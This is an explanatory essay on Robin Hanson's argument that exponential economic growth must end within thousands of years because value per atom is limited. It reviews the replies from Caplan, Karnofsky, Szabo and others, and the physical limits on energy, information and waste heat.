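# Robin Hanson's Atoms Argument Against Endless Economic Growth

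## What Hanson argued in 2009

In September 2009, Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, argued on his blog, Overcoming Bias, that steady exponential economic growth must end. His reason was that after a few thousand years, it would require an impossible amount of economic value for every atom within reach. This atoms argument concerns spans of ten thousand years, roughly the time since farming began, and a million years. It gives no reason to expect slow growth this century, and Hanson has long thought that growth might first become much faster.

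World output is the inflation-adjusted value of all the goods and services the world produces in a year. If it grows by a constant percentage each year, it doubles at regular intervals. This doubling time is about 35 years at 2% annual growth, 15 years at 4.7%, and a century at 0.7%. The growth factor is how many times larger the economy is at the end of a period than at its start. Ten doublings give a growth factor of about a thousand, twenty give about a million, and a period of T years with a doubling time of D years gives 2^(T/D). Multiplying the number of doublings by 0.301 gives the growth factor as a power of ten.

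### The exchange with Bryan Caplan

Hanson had already stated the conclusion in passing. He wrote that wages have risen because economies have grown faster than anyone could raise and train new people, but that growth at familiar rates could not last ten thousand more years. People would eventually learn everything worth knowing about how to arrange atoms, and because the speed of light would limit how fast they could acquire more, incomes would then have to fall.

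Bryan Caplan, a fellow economist at George Mason, quoted these remarks in a post at Econlib (2009). He said he was baffled by Hanson's pessimism, since Hanson had speculated that the economy might soon double every few days. Caplan expected working virtual reality within a century and saw no reason why growth of 1% or even 10% a year could not then continue forever inside simulations. "Economics is about value, not matter," he wrote. Hanson replied on 21 September with *Limits To Growth*, a post on Overcoming Bias that quantified his claim.

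### The two calculations

Hanson started from a world of about ten billion people (the true figure in 2009 was just under seven billion) with an average income about twenty times the subsistence level, which is just enough for a person to stay alive and raise replacements. He assumed the world economy doubles every fifteen years. That gives about 667 doublings in ten thousand years, and 2^667 is about 10^200, so the economy would grow by a factor of about 10^200.

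He then put the number of atoms at roughly 10^57 in the solar system and about 10^70 in the galaxy, which holds most of the mass within a million light-years. Today's economy supports 10^10 people, so one 10^200 times larger could support 10^210 people at today's average living standard. With 10^70 atoms available, each atom would have to support 10^140 people, or one person living 10^140 times better than people do now, or some mixture of the two.

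The other calculation assumes far slower growth over a longer time. An economy that doubles once a century grows about 0.7% a year. Over a million years, it would double ten thousand times and grow by a factor of 10^3010. With the same 10^70 atoms, each atom would have to support 10^2950 people at today's living standard.

Hanson's fifteen-year doubling time is rather short, since world output has recently grown at nearer 3% a year. But even 3% growth would multiply the economy by about 10^128 over ten thousand years, so each atom would have to support the equivalent of some 10^68 people at today's living standard. Errors in the atom count matter even less. If the galaxy held a thousand times as many atoms as Hanson supposed, an economy doubling every fifteen years would take only 150 more years to reach the same output per atom. The economy would reach the equivalent of one person per atom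 after about three thousand years on Hanson's fast assumption, and after about twenty thousand on his slow one.

Holden Karnofsky gave his own version of Hanson's Overcoming Bias analysis in *This Can't Go On* (2021), with growth of 2% a year and a limit about 8,200 years away. Readers who have met the argument elsewhere have probably seen his figures rather than Hanson's.

### The premises

Hanson did not number his premises, but the argument comes apart easily enough:

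1. Growth at a constant percentage compounds, so output eventually passes any fixed amount, however small the percentage.
2. The matter people can reach has a limit. Nothing outruns light, so in a given number of years they can reach at most what lies within that many light-years.
3. The value people can draw from each atom has a limit.
4. Total output is the number of atoms in use multiplied by the value per atom. It therefore has a ceiling at any given date, steady growth would sooner or later break through that ceiling, and so the growth rate must fall.

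The compounding premise is plain mathematics, and the premise about reachable matter rests on well-established physics, but neither stops growth without a limit on value per atom. The Earth contains roughly 10^50 atoms, so an economy that grew from using the whole Earth to using the whole galaxy would multiply its matter by 10^20. That increase accounts for only about 66 of the 667 doublings in the ten-thousand-year calculation. The other 600 would have to come from getting more value out of each atom. In the million-year calculation, matter accounts for about 66 of ten thousand doublings.

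So nearly everything depends on the limit to value per atom, for which Hanson had less support. He had once written that he knew of no law limiting economic value per atom, and in 2009 he offered only an estimate. It had two parts, because value can rise through more people or through better lives. Packing 10^140 or more lives like ours into an atom seemed to him "just physically impossible", even with quantum computers. For a single life 10^140 times better, he used an imaginary gamble with dice to suggest that no human being could value any experience so highly.

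He put the point another way in *Limits to Art*, also on Overcoming Bias. He accepted that people will go on finding new stories, art and theorems more or less forever, but argued that each will have very close substitutes among billions of earlier ones. "Creatures like us" will therefore gain little from it beyond the pleasure of novelty. This claim is narrower and more plausible than the claim that discovery ends. It is also about human psychology, so physics cannot settle it.

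### From slower growth to subsistence

Hanson concluded that within a million years the economic growth rate must fall below "feasible population growth rates", though he did not conclude that growth would stop altogether. He chose that threshold because he was mainly concerned with income per head, which falls whenever population grows faster than output.

Some growth would remain, since a civilization spreading outward keeps acquiring matter. But the volume of a sphere expanding at the speed of light grows only with the cube of time. If matter were spread evenly through space, the supply of atoms would be growing by about 0.03% a year after ten thousand years of expansion and by 0.0003% a year after a million, compared with 0.7% a year for a population that doubles every century.

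People in rich countries do not multiply that fast, and fertility there has often fallen below replacement level. Hanson addressed this in *Future Fertility*, an Overcoming Bias post from the same week. He regards low fertility in rich societies as an evolutionary mistake, in which instincts formed in poorer times respond wrongly to unfamiliar conditions. But some groups choose to have more children, and he named the Hutterites, the Hmong and the Mormons as examples. To the extent that children inherit this inclination, through genes or upbringing, such groups will make up a growing share of humanity. If one person in a thousand belonged to a group that doubled every century, and everyone else merely replaced themselves, the group would equal the rest of humanity in about a thousand years.

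Hanson expects that in the long run a substantial part of the population will be inclined to double at least every century. If output by then doubles only every two centuries, income per head halves every two centuries and falls from twenty times subsistence to subsistence in under nine hundred years. He thinks nothing stops the fall earlier, because the only fundamental limit is that people cannot have children they cannot afford. His argument requires that society remain competitive, without strong central coordination, and that enough people be free to choose how many children to have at something near the real cost. He later described his claims as best estimates, and as mostly about median income, which can fall while a minority stays rich.

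A commenter named Norman on Caplan's second Econlib post (2009) thought the argument was valid but did not accept its premises. As he reconstructed it, income is the only binding limit on population, finite matter is a binding limit on technology and hence on income, and the two together produce a "Cosmic Malthus", after Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued in 1798 that population tends to outgrow its food supply. Norman saw no reason to accept that income alone restrains population. People might, for instance, not want the population to exceed a certain size.

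Hanson argued that selection would eventually undo a general preference for small families. Such a preference holds population down only while nearly everyone shares it and passes it on; otherwise, a minority that prefers larger families eventually becomes the majority. This argument is fairly good, but its strength depends on how faithfully children inherit fertility over dozens of generations, for which Hanson offered examples rather than measurements. He conceded that any particular group might fragment or assimilate, and that researchers still do not understand the fall in fertility well.

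Caplan, rather surprisingly, agreed with most of it. In a third post at Econlib he accepted the return to subsistence for flesh-and-blood lives, though not for simulated ones, and added caveats. Even if population growth must eventually lower incomes, it need not lower them now or soon. A family that dislikes the trend can have fewer children and invest the savings for them, and its descendants will be outnumbered but need not die out. The most important caveat seems to be about the meaning of "subsistence". In Hanson's future the average person can afford to raise only two children, because children have become so expensive relative to everything else. Entertainment, art and science might be superb and cheap, and anyone willing to have one fewer child could buy an enormous amount of them. On this reading, the descendants Hanson describes care far more about having children than people do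 today, and they need not be miserable. Norman said that with these caveats he could probably agree.

Nick Szabo, a computer scientist known for early work on digital currency, also found the argument good. On his blog, Unenumerated, he wrote that the Malthusian future was far off in human terms but only "an eyeblink" away in cosmic terms. He saw culture as a possible escape, because it changes faster than genes and might keep undoing selection's effects on fertility. He doubted how far this would go, because ideas also compete to spread and minds running on computers might reproduce as fast as culture changes. His main objection was that atoms are the wrong thing to count, since a civilization could store information in light instead. But he thought this would only delay "cosmic Malthus", a phrase he credited to Norman, as long as Darwinian competition in reproduction continued.

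One of Szabo's readers objected that almost none of the major Malthusian predictions had come true. Szabo replied that Malthusian conditions were normal before the agricultural revolution that accompanied Britain's Industrial Revolution. He added that arguments about materials do not show whether value per head can keep growing.

Even if the atoms argument is correct, incomes need not fall to subsistence. A world government that controlled reproduction would keep incomes high after growth stopped.

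### Hanson's later statements

Hanson returned to the subject in *The Age of Em* (2016), which describes a society of "ems", computer emulations of particular human brains, whose economy might double every month or so. Early in the book he explains why such fast growth cannot last. Unless we greatly misunderstand physical law, he writes, substantial growth must end "soon" on a timescale of billions of years. He expects steeply diminishing returns in the search for useful designs and, perhaps a little later, in the search for designs that serve art and entertainment. Over most of future history, growth would be too slow to notice.

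Hanson repeats the calculation in one line of the chapter, where he says that a million years of growth at the last century's rates would multiply the economy by 10^3000. That figure fits an economy that doubles once a century, as in his slower calculation of 2009. But a few pages earlier he says the industrial economy doubles every fifteen years, which would give a factor of about 10^20,000 over a million years. The error makes his case look weaker than it would be under his own assumptions, so his argument does not depend on it.

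The book keeps a qualification that Hanson made in 2009. His limit on value applies to creatures like us, and minds of another design might not be bound by it. Growth on that scale seems physically impossible "at least for value gains of human-like psychologies". He uses human beings only as a reference point and does not predict that our distant descendants will have human-like minds. Someone might create beings who care enormously about fine details of design that take billions of years to discover. Hanson sees little reason to expect such beings but does not rule them out, and the limit on value per atom would need a separate defence for them. The book also keeps the forecast of near-subsistence living standards and now spells out the exception, which is that a government spanning the universe, or many immovable local ones, might regulate reproduction strictly enough to prevent that outcome.

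Hanson has since changed his mind about the nearer future. In *Turn the Ship, or Abandon It*, on Overcoming Bias, he writes that he used to expect rapid growth by default but now expects several centuries of economic decline, with a pause in innovation, to begin in about forty years. He expects world population to fall, then rise again through insular groups with many children, such as the Amish and Orthodox Jews. This is the mechanism described in *Future Fertility*, and in this forecast it operates long before the economy runs short of atoms.

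## How much matter, energy and information growth could use

### The count of atoms

A large error in the estimate of reachable matter would barely weaken the atoms argument. At 2% growth a year, an economy becomes ten times larger every 116 years, so a tenfold error in the estimate would move the limit by only 116 years.

The usual figure of 10^70 atoms for the galaxy is probably too high. Karnofsky reached roughly that number by taking a high estimate of the Milky Way's mass, 4.5 trillion times the Sun's, and dividing it by the mass of a hydrogen atom. But most of this mass is dark matter, which astronomers detect only through its gravity and which probably isn't made of atoms. *What Is the Upper Limit of Value?* (Anders Sandberg and David Manheim, 2021) puts the galaxy's mass at 1.5 trillion Suns, of which about 6.5% is ordinary matter. That ordinary matter comes to about 10^68 atoms.

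Nobody could reach all of these atoms in time, either. Karnofsky's limit is 8,200 years away, and nothing can travel more than 8,200 light-years by then, whereas the galaxy is about 100,000 light-years across. If stars filled its disc evenly, fewer than 3% of them would be in range. Together, the two corrections cut the supply from 10^70 atoms to about 3 × 10^66. But at 2% growth, each atom would have to support an economy the size of today's only about 400 years sooner, in roughly 7,700 years instead of 8,100.

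Underestimating the number of available atoms would matter just as little. The observable universe contains roughly 10^80 atoms, and having all of them would allow less than 1,200 more years of growth at 2%. Because the expansion of space is accelerating, people could never reach more than about 5% of the galaxies now visible, even at the speed of light.

### The speed of light

If a civilization expands at the speed of light, the volume within its reach grows with the cube of time. After t years, that volume is growing at a rate of 3/t a year, which is 3% after a century, 2% after 150 years and 0.3% after a thousand.

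Economic growth could continue long after 150 years, because the civilization would have used hardly any of the matter already within range. But if it used each new region only as intensively as the last, the volume it occupied would have to grow 2% a year, and once that volume was 150 light-years in radius, its edge would have to move faster than light. McInnes called this the "light cage limit" in 2002 and, according to *The Ĝ Infrared Search for Extraterrestrial Civilizations with Large Energy Supplies* (2014), thought a civilization that reached it would either collapse or agree to restrain its growth. The geometry alone requires neither outcome, since the civilization could keep expanding at a constant speed while its growth rate fell towards zero.

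Sandberg and Manheim asked what growth rate the whole galaxy could support over the next 100,000 years, about the time light takes to cross it. Growth of 2% a year would multiply world output by 10^860. For comparison, they calculated the annual return that several imaginary uses of the galaxy would give on the present value of all human production. Converting the galaxy's mass into plutonium, at about $5 a milligram, would give 0.075% a year. Converting it into 4 × 10^40 people who each produce $1 million a year, starting immediately, would give 0.08%. If each of those people produced as much as the whole world does now, the figure would be 0.1%, and if each produced 10^100 dollars a year, 0.3%. Over 60,000 years, the least time anyone would need to reach the far side of the galaxy, the last figure would be about 0.5%.

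In their calculation, Sandberg and Manheim value human production at $50 quadrillion, but $100 trillion a year discounted at 2% is worth $5 quadrillion. Correcting this tenfold error changes the rates by a few thousandths of a percentage point.

A more serious reservation is that the higher figures do not come from physics. Someone who produces 10^100 dollars a year produces 10^86 times as much as today's entire world, and no physical law makes that the maximum. For growth to average 2%, each person would have to produce more than 10^800 dollars a year. This seems absurd because of how much people would have to value, not because of a physical limit. Sandberg and Manheim argue separately that how much people can value is also limited.

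### Information instead of atoms

One of Karnofsky's readers objected that atoms are the wrong thing to count, because a radio broadcast of an opera has economic value but uses up no atoms. The reader saw the real limit as the amount of information a region of space can hold, and thought it too large to matter over the periods in question.

Physicists estimate that limit using the Bekenstein bound, named after Jacob Bekenstein. Under this bound, the information in a region cannot exceed a fixed multiple of its radius times its total energy, with mass counted as energy. For the Earth this comes to about 10^75 bits, or 10^25 bits per atom, and for the galaxy to about 4 × 10^106 bits. Other readers calculated that an economy that started with a single bit and grew 2% a year would reach the Earth's bound in about 8,700 years and the galaxy's in about 12,400. Starting from one bit makes these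 estimates longer. If today's economy already uses 10^24 bits, it would reach the galaxy's bound in about 9,600 years.

These dates assume that value rises in proportion to the number of bits. It might well rise more slowly, since people presumably record the most valuable information first. It could also rise faster, because each added bit doubles the number of possible arrangements. Sandberg and Manheim use a much looser upper limit of 10^134 bits to calculate that the galaxy could store a number with 3 × 10^133 digits. By comparison, 10^860 has only 861 digits. They doubt that anyone would count this as wealth, except perhaps a badly designed AI whose goal was to maximize a number in its own memory.

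Szabo's proposal to store information in light, from *staving off cosmic malthus* (2009), is limited by the same bound. He estimated that turning the Sun's protons and neutrons into photons would make room for about 10^97 bits, but admitted that nobody knows how to break up a proton and that it may be impossible. His estimate is far too high, because the Bekenstein bound for an object of the Sun's mass and size is only about 4 × 10^82 bits. Even 10^97 bits would be only 10^40 times the number of atoms in the Sun, an increase that would take about 4,700 years at 2% growth.

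Stored information is of little use unless someone can process it, and processing takes energy. In *Universal Limits on Computation* (2004), Krauss and Starkman imagined a civilization that sends out machines at nearly the speed of light to gather energy and beam it home. They found that, because the expansion of space is accelerating, no observer could ever process more than about 1.35 × 10^120 bits. They concluded that Moore's law, under which computing power doubles every 18 months to two years, cannot last more than 600 years. An economy growing at 2% a year grows far more slowly, but it would still multiply by 10^120 in about 14,000 years.

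### Energy and waste heat

Limits on energy are much closer, at least for a civilization that stays on Earth. The physicist Tom Murphy, in *Limits to economic growth* (2022), starts from the fact that nearly all the energy people use ends up as heat. The Earth can lose this heat only by radiating it into space, and to radiate more it must become hotter. Murphy estimates the average surface temperature in kelvins as

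T = ((S + H) / 4σ)^(1/4) + 33

Here S is the sunlight the Earth absorbs, about 960 watts per square metre of its cross-section, and H is the waste heat per square metre of the same area, about 0.1 watts in 2000. The constant σ relates temperature to radiation, and the added 33 degrees allow for the greenhouse effect. Murphy assumes energy use grows 2.3% a year, or tenfold each century, which is close to the historical rate. At that rate, the surface would reach the boiling point of water in just over 400 years.

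Refining the estimate changes it little. In *Revisiting the physical limits to economic growth* (2025), the climate scientist Dorian Abbot and the economist Anup Malani checked it against more detailed climate models. They found that waste heat equal to between 10% and 21% of absorbed sunlight could be enough to make the oceans boil away, but this brings the date forward only to about 300 years from now. Even blocking out the Sun completely would delay boiling by only about 17 years, according to Murphy's formula.

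The growth rate matters far more. In 1975 the astrophysicist Sebastian von Hoerner assumed that energy use would grow 7% a year, and expected waste heat to warm the Earth by one degree by about 2050. Mullan and Haqq-Misra (2018), in *Population Growth, Energy Use, and the Implications for the Search for Extraterrestrial Intelligence*, repeated his calculation with the 2% growth of recent decades and found that waste heat would contribute substantially to warming by about 2260, and that the warming would reach twelve degrees around 2400. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, estimate that at 1% growth a planet like the Earth becomes uninhabitable within about a thousand years.

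Solar panels on the ground add little heat, because the sunlight would have warmed the Earth anyway. But at 2.3% growth, people would need all the sunlight that reaches the Earth in just over 400 years, so relying on solar power gains almost no time. Moving industry into space would remove the heat problem, as Abbot and Malani point out, and leave the more distant limits. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculated how long energy use could grow before reaching each one. Their estimates give the following times:

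| Limit on energy use | Years at 1% growth | Years at 15% growth |
|---|---|---|
| All the sunlight that reaches the Earth | 910 | 61 |
| Waste heat boils the Earth's surface | 1,000 | 67 |
| Fusion fuel in the oceans runs out | 1,930 | 147 |
| The entire output of the Sun | 3,060 | 204 |
| Expansion to other stars would have to outrun light | 4,360 | 237 |

The Sun emits about two billion times as much energy as reaches the Earth, but capturing all of it would sustain 15% growth for only 143 more years. Supplies beyond the Sun would not last much longer. According to the Center on Long-Term Risk's *The future of growth* (2017), turning all the ordinary matter between the galaxy's stars into new stars would sustain 2.3% growth for only about 50 extra years.

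Neither column is a forecast. The 1% rate is the one the Soviet astronomer Nikolai Kardashev used in 1964. Energy use has grown about 2.1% a year since then, which would roughly halve the times in that column. The 15% rate is the recent growth of AI's electricity demand. The table applies it to all energy use from the start, although Nachtrieb and Smith say AI used only 1.5% of the world's electricity in 2024. Starting from AI's consumption would add about 40 years to each time in that column. It is also doubtful that 15% growth would last that long. Nachtrieb and Smith expect higher electricity prices and more efficient computing to slow it.

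### Output per unit of energy

These limits on energy use limit world output only if output per unit of energy cannot keep rising, and so far it has kept rising. Abbot and Malani calculate the growth of energy use as population growth plus growth in income per head, minus growth in output per unit of energy. Between 1965 and 2020 these were 1.54%, 1.73% and 1.2% a year, so energy use grew by 2.07% a year. If population and energy use stopped growing and output per unit of energy kept rising at the same pace, income per head could still rise 1.2% a year.

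Partial progress of this kind only delays the heat limit. Hein and Rudelle (2020), in *Energy Limits to the Gross Domestic Product on Earth*, found that world output has risen about 1.5% for each 1% rise in energy production since 1960. They assumed that this pattern would continue and that growth would end once the Earth had warmed by seven degrees. On these assumptions, output growing 2% a year would still reach the limit within a few centuries, because energy use would keep growing at about 1.4% a year.

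Abbot and Malani also built a model in which efficiency need not improve at its historical rate. They held output growth constant, let innovation depend on the number of workers and on how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and calculated how much energy the economy would need. If ideas become harder to find slightly more slowly than the historical record suggests, the economy never reaches the heat limit, which Abbot and Malani cautiously interpret as not reaching it for at least a thousand years. If the past pattern continues, the economy reaches the limit in about 300 years. With the median estimate across industries, it does so in less than a century.

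This extreme sensitivity is partly a product of the model. Energy accounts for only about 2% of the model's output, so energy use must grow five percentage points faster to make up for productivity growth that is 0.1 points too slow. A real economy would probably grow more slowly instead. The results are therefore good evidence that nobody can confidently predict when growth would reach the heat limit, but weaker evidence that growth could avoid it.

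Murphy doubts that efficiency can improve for long. Electric motors are already 80–90% efficient, and LED lamps are within a factor of three of the theoretical maximum. Further growth would have to come from activities that need almost no energy or materials. If such activities make up half the economy when energy use stops growing, and the economy then grows 2.3% a year, the physical share of the economy falls to 5% after a century and 0.5% after two. Food, fuel and materials would become almost free. Murphy finds this ludicrous because they are scarce and everyone needs them. He argues that one person could buy them all and raise the price.

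The point about a single buyer is weak because it concerns who owns resources, and because people who already have enough to eat need not bid up the price of food as they get richer. His broader point is stronger. If nothing can replace energy and materials, they will take a growing share of spending and hold back the rest of the economy. Abbot and Malani's growth model cannot settle this, because it assumes that substitution is fairly easy. They show that industry has quickly changed its mix of materials, using relatively less land and lead and more aluminium and lithium, but replacing one material with another is much easier than doing without energy.

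The optimists could be right about efficiency for the next few centuries, but growth on the scale of the atoms argument would require far larger efficiency gains. The Sun's output is about 2 × 10^13 times present energy use, while 8,200 years of 2% growth would make the economy 3 × 10^70 times larger. A civilization that captured all the Sun's energy would have to get more than 10^57 times as much value from each unit as people do today.

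## How much value an atom could hold

Caplan disputed Hanson's premise about value, not his physics. In his second post at Econlib, he imagined a universe containing one person and a very good virtual reality machine, inside which whatever the person thinks happens. If this person accepts virtual reality as a good substitute for the real thing, Caplan asked, why not call him infinitely better off than people today, rather than just 10^140 times better off? Caplan doubted that anyone would care whether a simulation was accurate in microscopic detail, so the example needs few atoms.

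Hanson answered in a note added to his post at Overcoming Bias. He measures a living standard by what people would give up to have it, so an infinitely high one would be worth any sacrifice. He thought someone with an income like ours would neither stake half of it on an arbitrarily small chance of playing god nor live on half of it for most of their life in exchange for an arbitrarily short time in the machine.

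The question about time is easier to judge than the one about chances. A tenth of a second is about the shortest time anyone could notice, and an eighty-year life contains 25 billion such moments. Hardly anyone would accept decades on half their income in exchange for a tenth of a second as a god. If so, a moment of godhood is worth less than 25 billion ordinary moments, which is far less than 10^140.

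Jordan Amdahl, one of Caplan's readers, pointed out that having every wish granted need not bring infinite satisfaction. People would satisfy their most important wishes first, and each later wish would add less. If each wish were worth half as much as the one before, an endless series would be worth only twice as much as the first wish.

### The dice gamble

Hanson's imaginary gamble depends on risk aversion, the preference for a sure gain over a gamble with the same average payoff. Economists model it with a utility function, a formula for how much a person benefits from a given income. Each extra dollar adds less utility as income rises. Hanson first assumed that utility is the square root of income.

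For someone at subsistence, with an income of 1, a sure rise to today's average of 20 would lift utility from 1 to about 4.5, a gain of 3.5. An income of 10^140 would give a utility of 10^70. If they could instead roll 69 ten-sided dice and receive that income only if every die showed a one, their chance would be 1 in 10^69 and their average gain in utility about 10. They should therefore choose the dice over the sure twentyfold rise. Hanson thought no experience could tempt a human being to take that gamble.

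His result depends heavily on his choice of the square root. He also tried a fourth root and reported 35 dice, but the correct number is 34. The last two rows of the table below use functions he did not try. Income, c, is in multiples of subsistence, and anyone who loses the gamble stays at subsistence.

| Utility function | Smallest chance worth taking | Most dice the person would roll |
|---|---|---|
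| Square root of c | 1 in 3 × 10^69 | 69 |
| Fourth root of c | 1 in 9 × 10^34 | 34 |
| Logarithm of c | 1 in 108 | 2 |
| 1 − 1/c | 95% | none |

Both of Hanson's functions assume fairly mild risk aversion. With logarithmic utility, the person would want a chance of about 1 in 108, which no longer seems absurd. With the last function, utility can never exceed 1 and twenty times subsistence provides 0.95, so a gamble could add little. The economist Philip Trammell, in *New Products and Long Term Welfare*, says that people who estimate the relation between consumption and utility tend to find such a ceiling.

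So the gamble is weaker evidence than Hanson wanted. An income 10^140 times subsistence seems impossibly wonderful only if utility keeps rising steeply with income. If utility levels off, such an income would be a small improvement on today's, and people's refusal to take the gamble would be no evidence that the income is impossible. But this doesn't help Caplan much either, because if utility has a ceiling, even a god would be only slightly better off than someone with a good salary.

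### A perfect year for every atom

Some of Karnofsky's readers thought that growing creativity could raise the quality of life without limit. In *More on “multiple world-size economies per atom”*, Karnofsky granted that an economy could reach the required size without fitting anything into individual atoms. If the market valued some new experience at 10^85 of today's dollars, one person buying it at full price would be enough, even though a human body contains only about 10^28 atoms.

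That price is 10^71 times what the whole world produces in a year. Karnofsky reasoned that a risk-neutral person, who cares only about the average payoff, would accept almost certain immediate death for a 1 in 10^71 chance of the experience. If there were one such person for every atom in the galaxy and they all took the gamble, there would be about a 90% chance that every one of them died. He admitted in a footnote that risk neutrality is a doubtful assumption. Someone might spend enough on the experience to have saved an enormous number of other lives without valuing it nearly that many times as much as their own life. Hanson's dice example has the same weakness, since a rich enough person will pay a great deal for a small benefit.

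Karnofsky's other illustration involves no gambles. He supposed that the best second of someone's life was worth as much as the world's output for a year, and imagined a "perfect year" in which every second was as good. He then assigned a perfect year to every atom in the galaxy. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, although he wrote 3 × 10^8. With the right figure, the perfect years would be worth 3 × 10^77 times today's annual output, and growth of 2% a year would reach that level in about 9,000 years, roughly a century sooner than he calculated. After another 1,200 years of growth, each atom's year would have to be worth about 20 billion times as much as a perfect year.

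Hanson argued that one second could not be worth more than a year's world output, because that output includes the second's value. This isn't quite right, since official output leaves out most of life's best moments, which nobody pays for. But even if the second were worth a million times more, the date would move by only 700 years.

Karnofsky conceded that he had never meant to prove 2% growth impossible. He thought that to build such a valuable economy, people would have to discover the basic principles of what they value and how to arrange matter to produce it. They would then probably rearrange the galaxy and come close to the limit in a burst, instead of growing 2% a year for thousands of years. This argument is speculative, but it doesn't depend on where the limit lies.

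### Dividing value among atoms

Another reader objected to dividing value by the number of atoms. Jeff Bezos had 78 organs and about $200 billion, or nearly $3 billion per organ, and the reader had no idea how high this average would have to be to become implausible. A liver on its own could hardly be worth billions, but a liver that is part of Bezos, with all his influence on the world, might be. The reader thought the same was true of collections of atoms.

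The objection is right that we can't infer a single atom's value from the average per atom, but it doesn't show that growth can be endless. Bezos's fortune is a claim on what many other people and machines produce. The atoms argument already counts every atom anyone could use, so no one outside that total could supply more value.

The philosopher Eric Schliesser (2022) wrote in *On What we Owe the Future, Part 3* that he did not understand why value added per atom could not keep rising. He was discussing a book by William MacAskill that uses the argument. A commenter sarcastically suggested assigning a million dollars to each atom. Even at that value, the galaxy's 10^70 atoms would be worth only 10^62 times today's annual output, a level that 2% growth would reach in about 7,200 years. But Schliesser's question is fair, and physics alone does not answer it.

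Toby Ord, another philosopher, gave reasons for this in a 2009 comment on Hanson's blog. Physicists conjecture that any region of space has only finitely many distinguishable states. Ord noted that the conjecture might be false. Even if it is true, nobody knows how large the limit is or how fast it rises with the region's volume. Perhaps some arrangements of matter also have infinite value. William Kiely later quoted Ord's comment when discussing Karnofsky's essay.

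Kiely thought the uncertainty about the limit's size mattered. A digital mind that used a million times as much computation as a human brain might have far more than a million times the welfare. Value would then rise faster than the number of atoms, and an estimate of value per atom based on humans would be too low. Kiely did not know how likely this was, and there seems to be no good way to find out yet.

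### Arrangements and the beings who value them

The arithmetic supports Ord. Sandberg and Manheim allow the galaxy 10^134 bits, which have 2^(10^134) possible states. An economy growing 2% a year would need more than 10^135 years to grow by that factor. If value could rise in proportion to the number of possible states, physics would not meaningfully limit growth over ten thousand years, or even a million.

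However, the number of arrangements is a poor guide to the value of the best one. A hundred books can stand on a shelf in about 10^158 orders, but nobody would pay 10^158 times the price of a book for the best order. A commenter at Overcoming Bias similarly said that most arrangements of atoms are disordered and have no value. Another thought that nobody could imagine what it would be like to know every interesting truth, so nobody could judge what growth such knowledge might allow. Both could be right, because valuable arrangements may be very rare and a few of them may still be extraordinarily good. A useful limit on value therefore has to come from the beings who do the valuing.

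Sandberg and Manheim try to derive a limit on value. They count one state of the world as more valuable than another if someone would choose it over the other. The chooser is a physical being who must represent and compare the options, and a finite universe contains only finitely many options. So the best state can be only a finite number of steps above the worst.

Some people nevertheless regard certain goods as infinitely better than others. Sandberg and Manheim reply that in a finite universe a large enough finite value leads to the same choices. The galaxy has enough mass for fewer than 10^46 blueberries, so someone who would not give up a banana for any number of blueberries behaves like someone who values a banana at 10^46 blueberries. If there are three such ranks of goods and at most M of each, then weights of 1, M + 1 and (M + 1)² reproduce the ranking. Sandberg and Manheim give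 the highest weight as M² + 1, which is too small, but correcting it does not change their conclusion.

Gambles need separate treatment, because someone who would accept any chance of a prize, however small, must value the prize without limit. Sandberg and Manheim imagine a man named Robert who prefers a 1 in 10^100 chance of $100 billion to a certain dollar. If the chance really is that small, Robert could never reasonably believe he had won, because error or delusion would be far more likely even with bank statements, newspaper reports and the word of everyone he knows. They conclude that decisions should ignore a chance too small for any possible evidence to overcome. As a generous upper limit on the strength of evidence, they suggest odds of about e^(10^123) to 1.

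The same reasoning makes Hanson's dice a less reliable test. Anyone who saw 69 dice all show a one should suspect a trick or a hallucination. People might refuse the gamble because they distrust such chances, however much they value the prize.

If current physics is roughly right, Sandberg and Manheim have a good answer to Caplan's infinitely happy god and to Ord's suggestion of infinite value. But their ceiling is far too high for Hanson's purposes. An economy growing at 2% a year would take about 5 × 10^124 years to grow by a factor of e^(10^123). To show that growth must slow within ten thousand years, Hanson still needs his claim about what "creatures like us" can value. He bases that claim on intuition and some knowledge of human beings, but has no measurement to support it.

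### What growth would measure

The meaning of a growth factor of 10^200 is also unclear. By 2% growth, Karnofsky meant a 2% increase each year in whatever is valuable about the world's output, which is not what official statistics measure.

Statisticians measure long-run growth by chaining. They value the output of two neighbouring years at the same prices, calculate a growth rate, and then multiply the yearly results together, rather than comparing today's goods directly with those of the distant past. The economist Horii (2025) shows in *Non-Exponential Growth Theory* that chaining can produce steady exponential growth even if the quantity, quality and variety of goods never grow exponentially.

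In his simplest example, one new medicine appears each period. It costs 2 at first, 1 in the next period and nothing after that, while its output rises from one unit to two and then stays at three. At current prices, each period's output is worth 4, made up of one unit of the newest medicine at 2 and two units of the previous one at 1. At those prices, the previous period's output is worth only 1, so measured output quadruples every period. After 233 periods it would be more than 10^140 times larger, though people would have only 233 more medicines and the economy would make about 700 units in all.

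So value per atom, as official statistics would measure it, has no obvious ceiling. In Horii's fuller model, how much better off people become depends on the measure. A typical consumer's utility rises by the same amount each year, while measured output grows exponentially. A third measure is the budget people would need today, if they could buy only today's goods, to be as well off as they will be at a later date. In the model this budget grows faster than exponentially and becomes infinite after a finite time, because no quantity of the old goods can make up for the lack of new ones. With the values Horii uses to illustrate the model, measured growth is 2% a year and the required budget becomes infinite in less than 200 years.

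Trammell makes a similar point by supposing that horses were the only consumer good in the Golden Horde, a medieval Mongol state. He thinks no number of horses would have made its middle class as well off as the middle class of a rich country today, even if everyone's herd had grown equally. If he is right, modern consumption is not a meaningful multiple of theirs. The economist William Nordhaus proposed valuing a new product by the income that would compensate people for doing without it. Trammell replies that for some products no income would be enough.

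The value of new goods is hard to estimate even over short periods. In *Estimating the Benefits of New Products* (2019), Diewert and Feenstra compared two utility functions using sales data on frozen juice, and one gave gains from new products about five times as large as the other. *A geometrical imaging of the real gap between economies* (2017) explains that the result of chaining also depends on the path an economy takes, so an economy that returned to exactly its original condition might still appear to have grown. Over ten thousand years, such errors could become enormous.

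Trammell proposes a utility function that allows for new products. In his model the ceiling on a person's utility is L/(η − 1), where L is the range of distinct products and η, which is greater than 1, reflects how quickly people tire of more of each. More horses or bigger loaves of bread only bring people closer to the ceiling, but a new kind of product raises it. Welfare per person could then grow without limit. In the abstract of his later paper, which appears in Marginal Revolution's *Growth models and new goods* (2023), he concludes that the usual models tend to understate the welfare benefits of growth.

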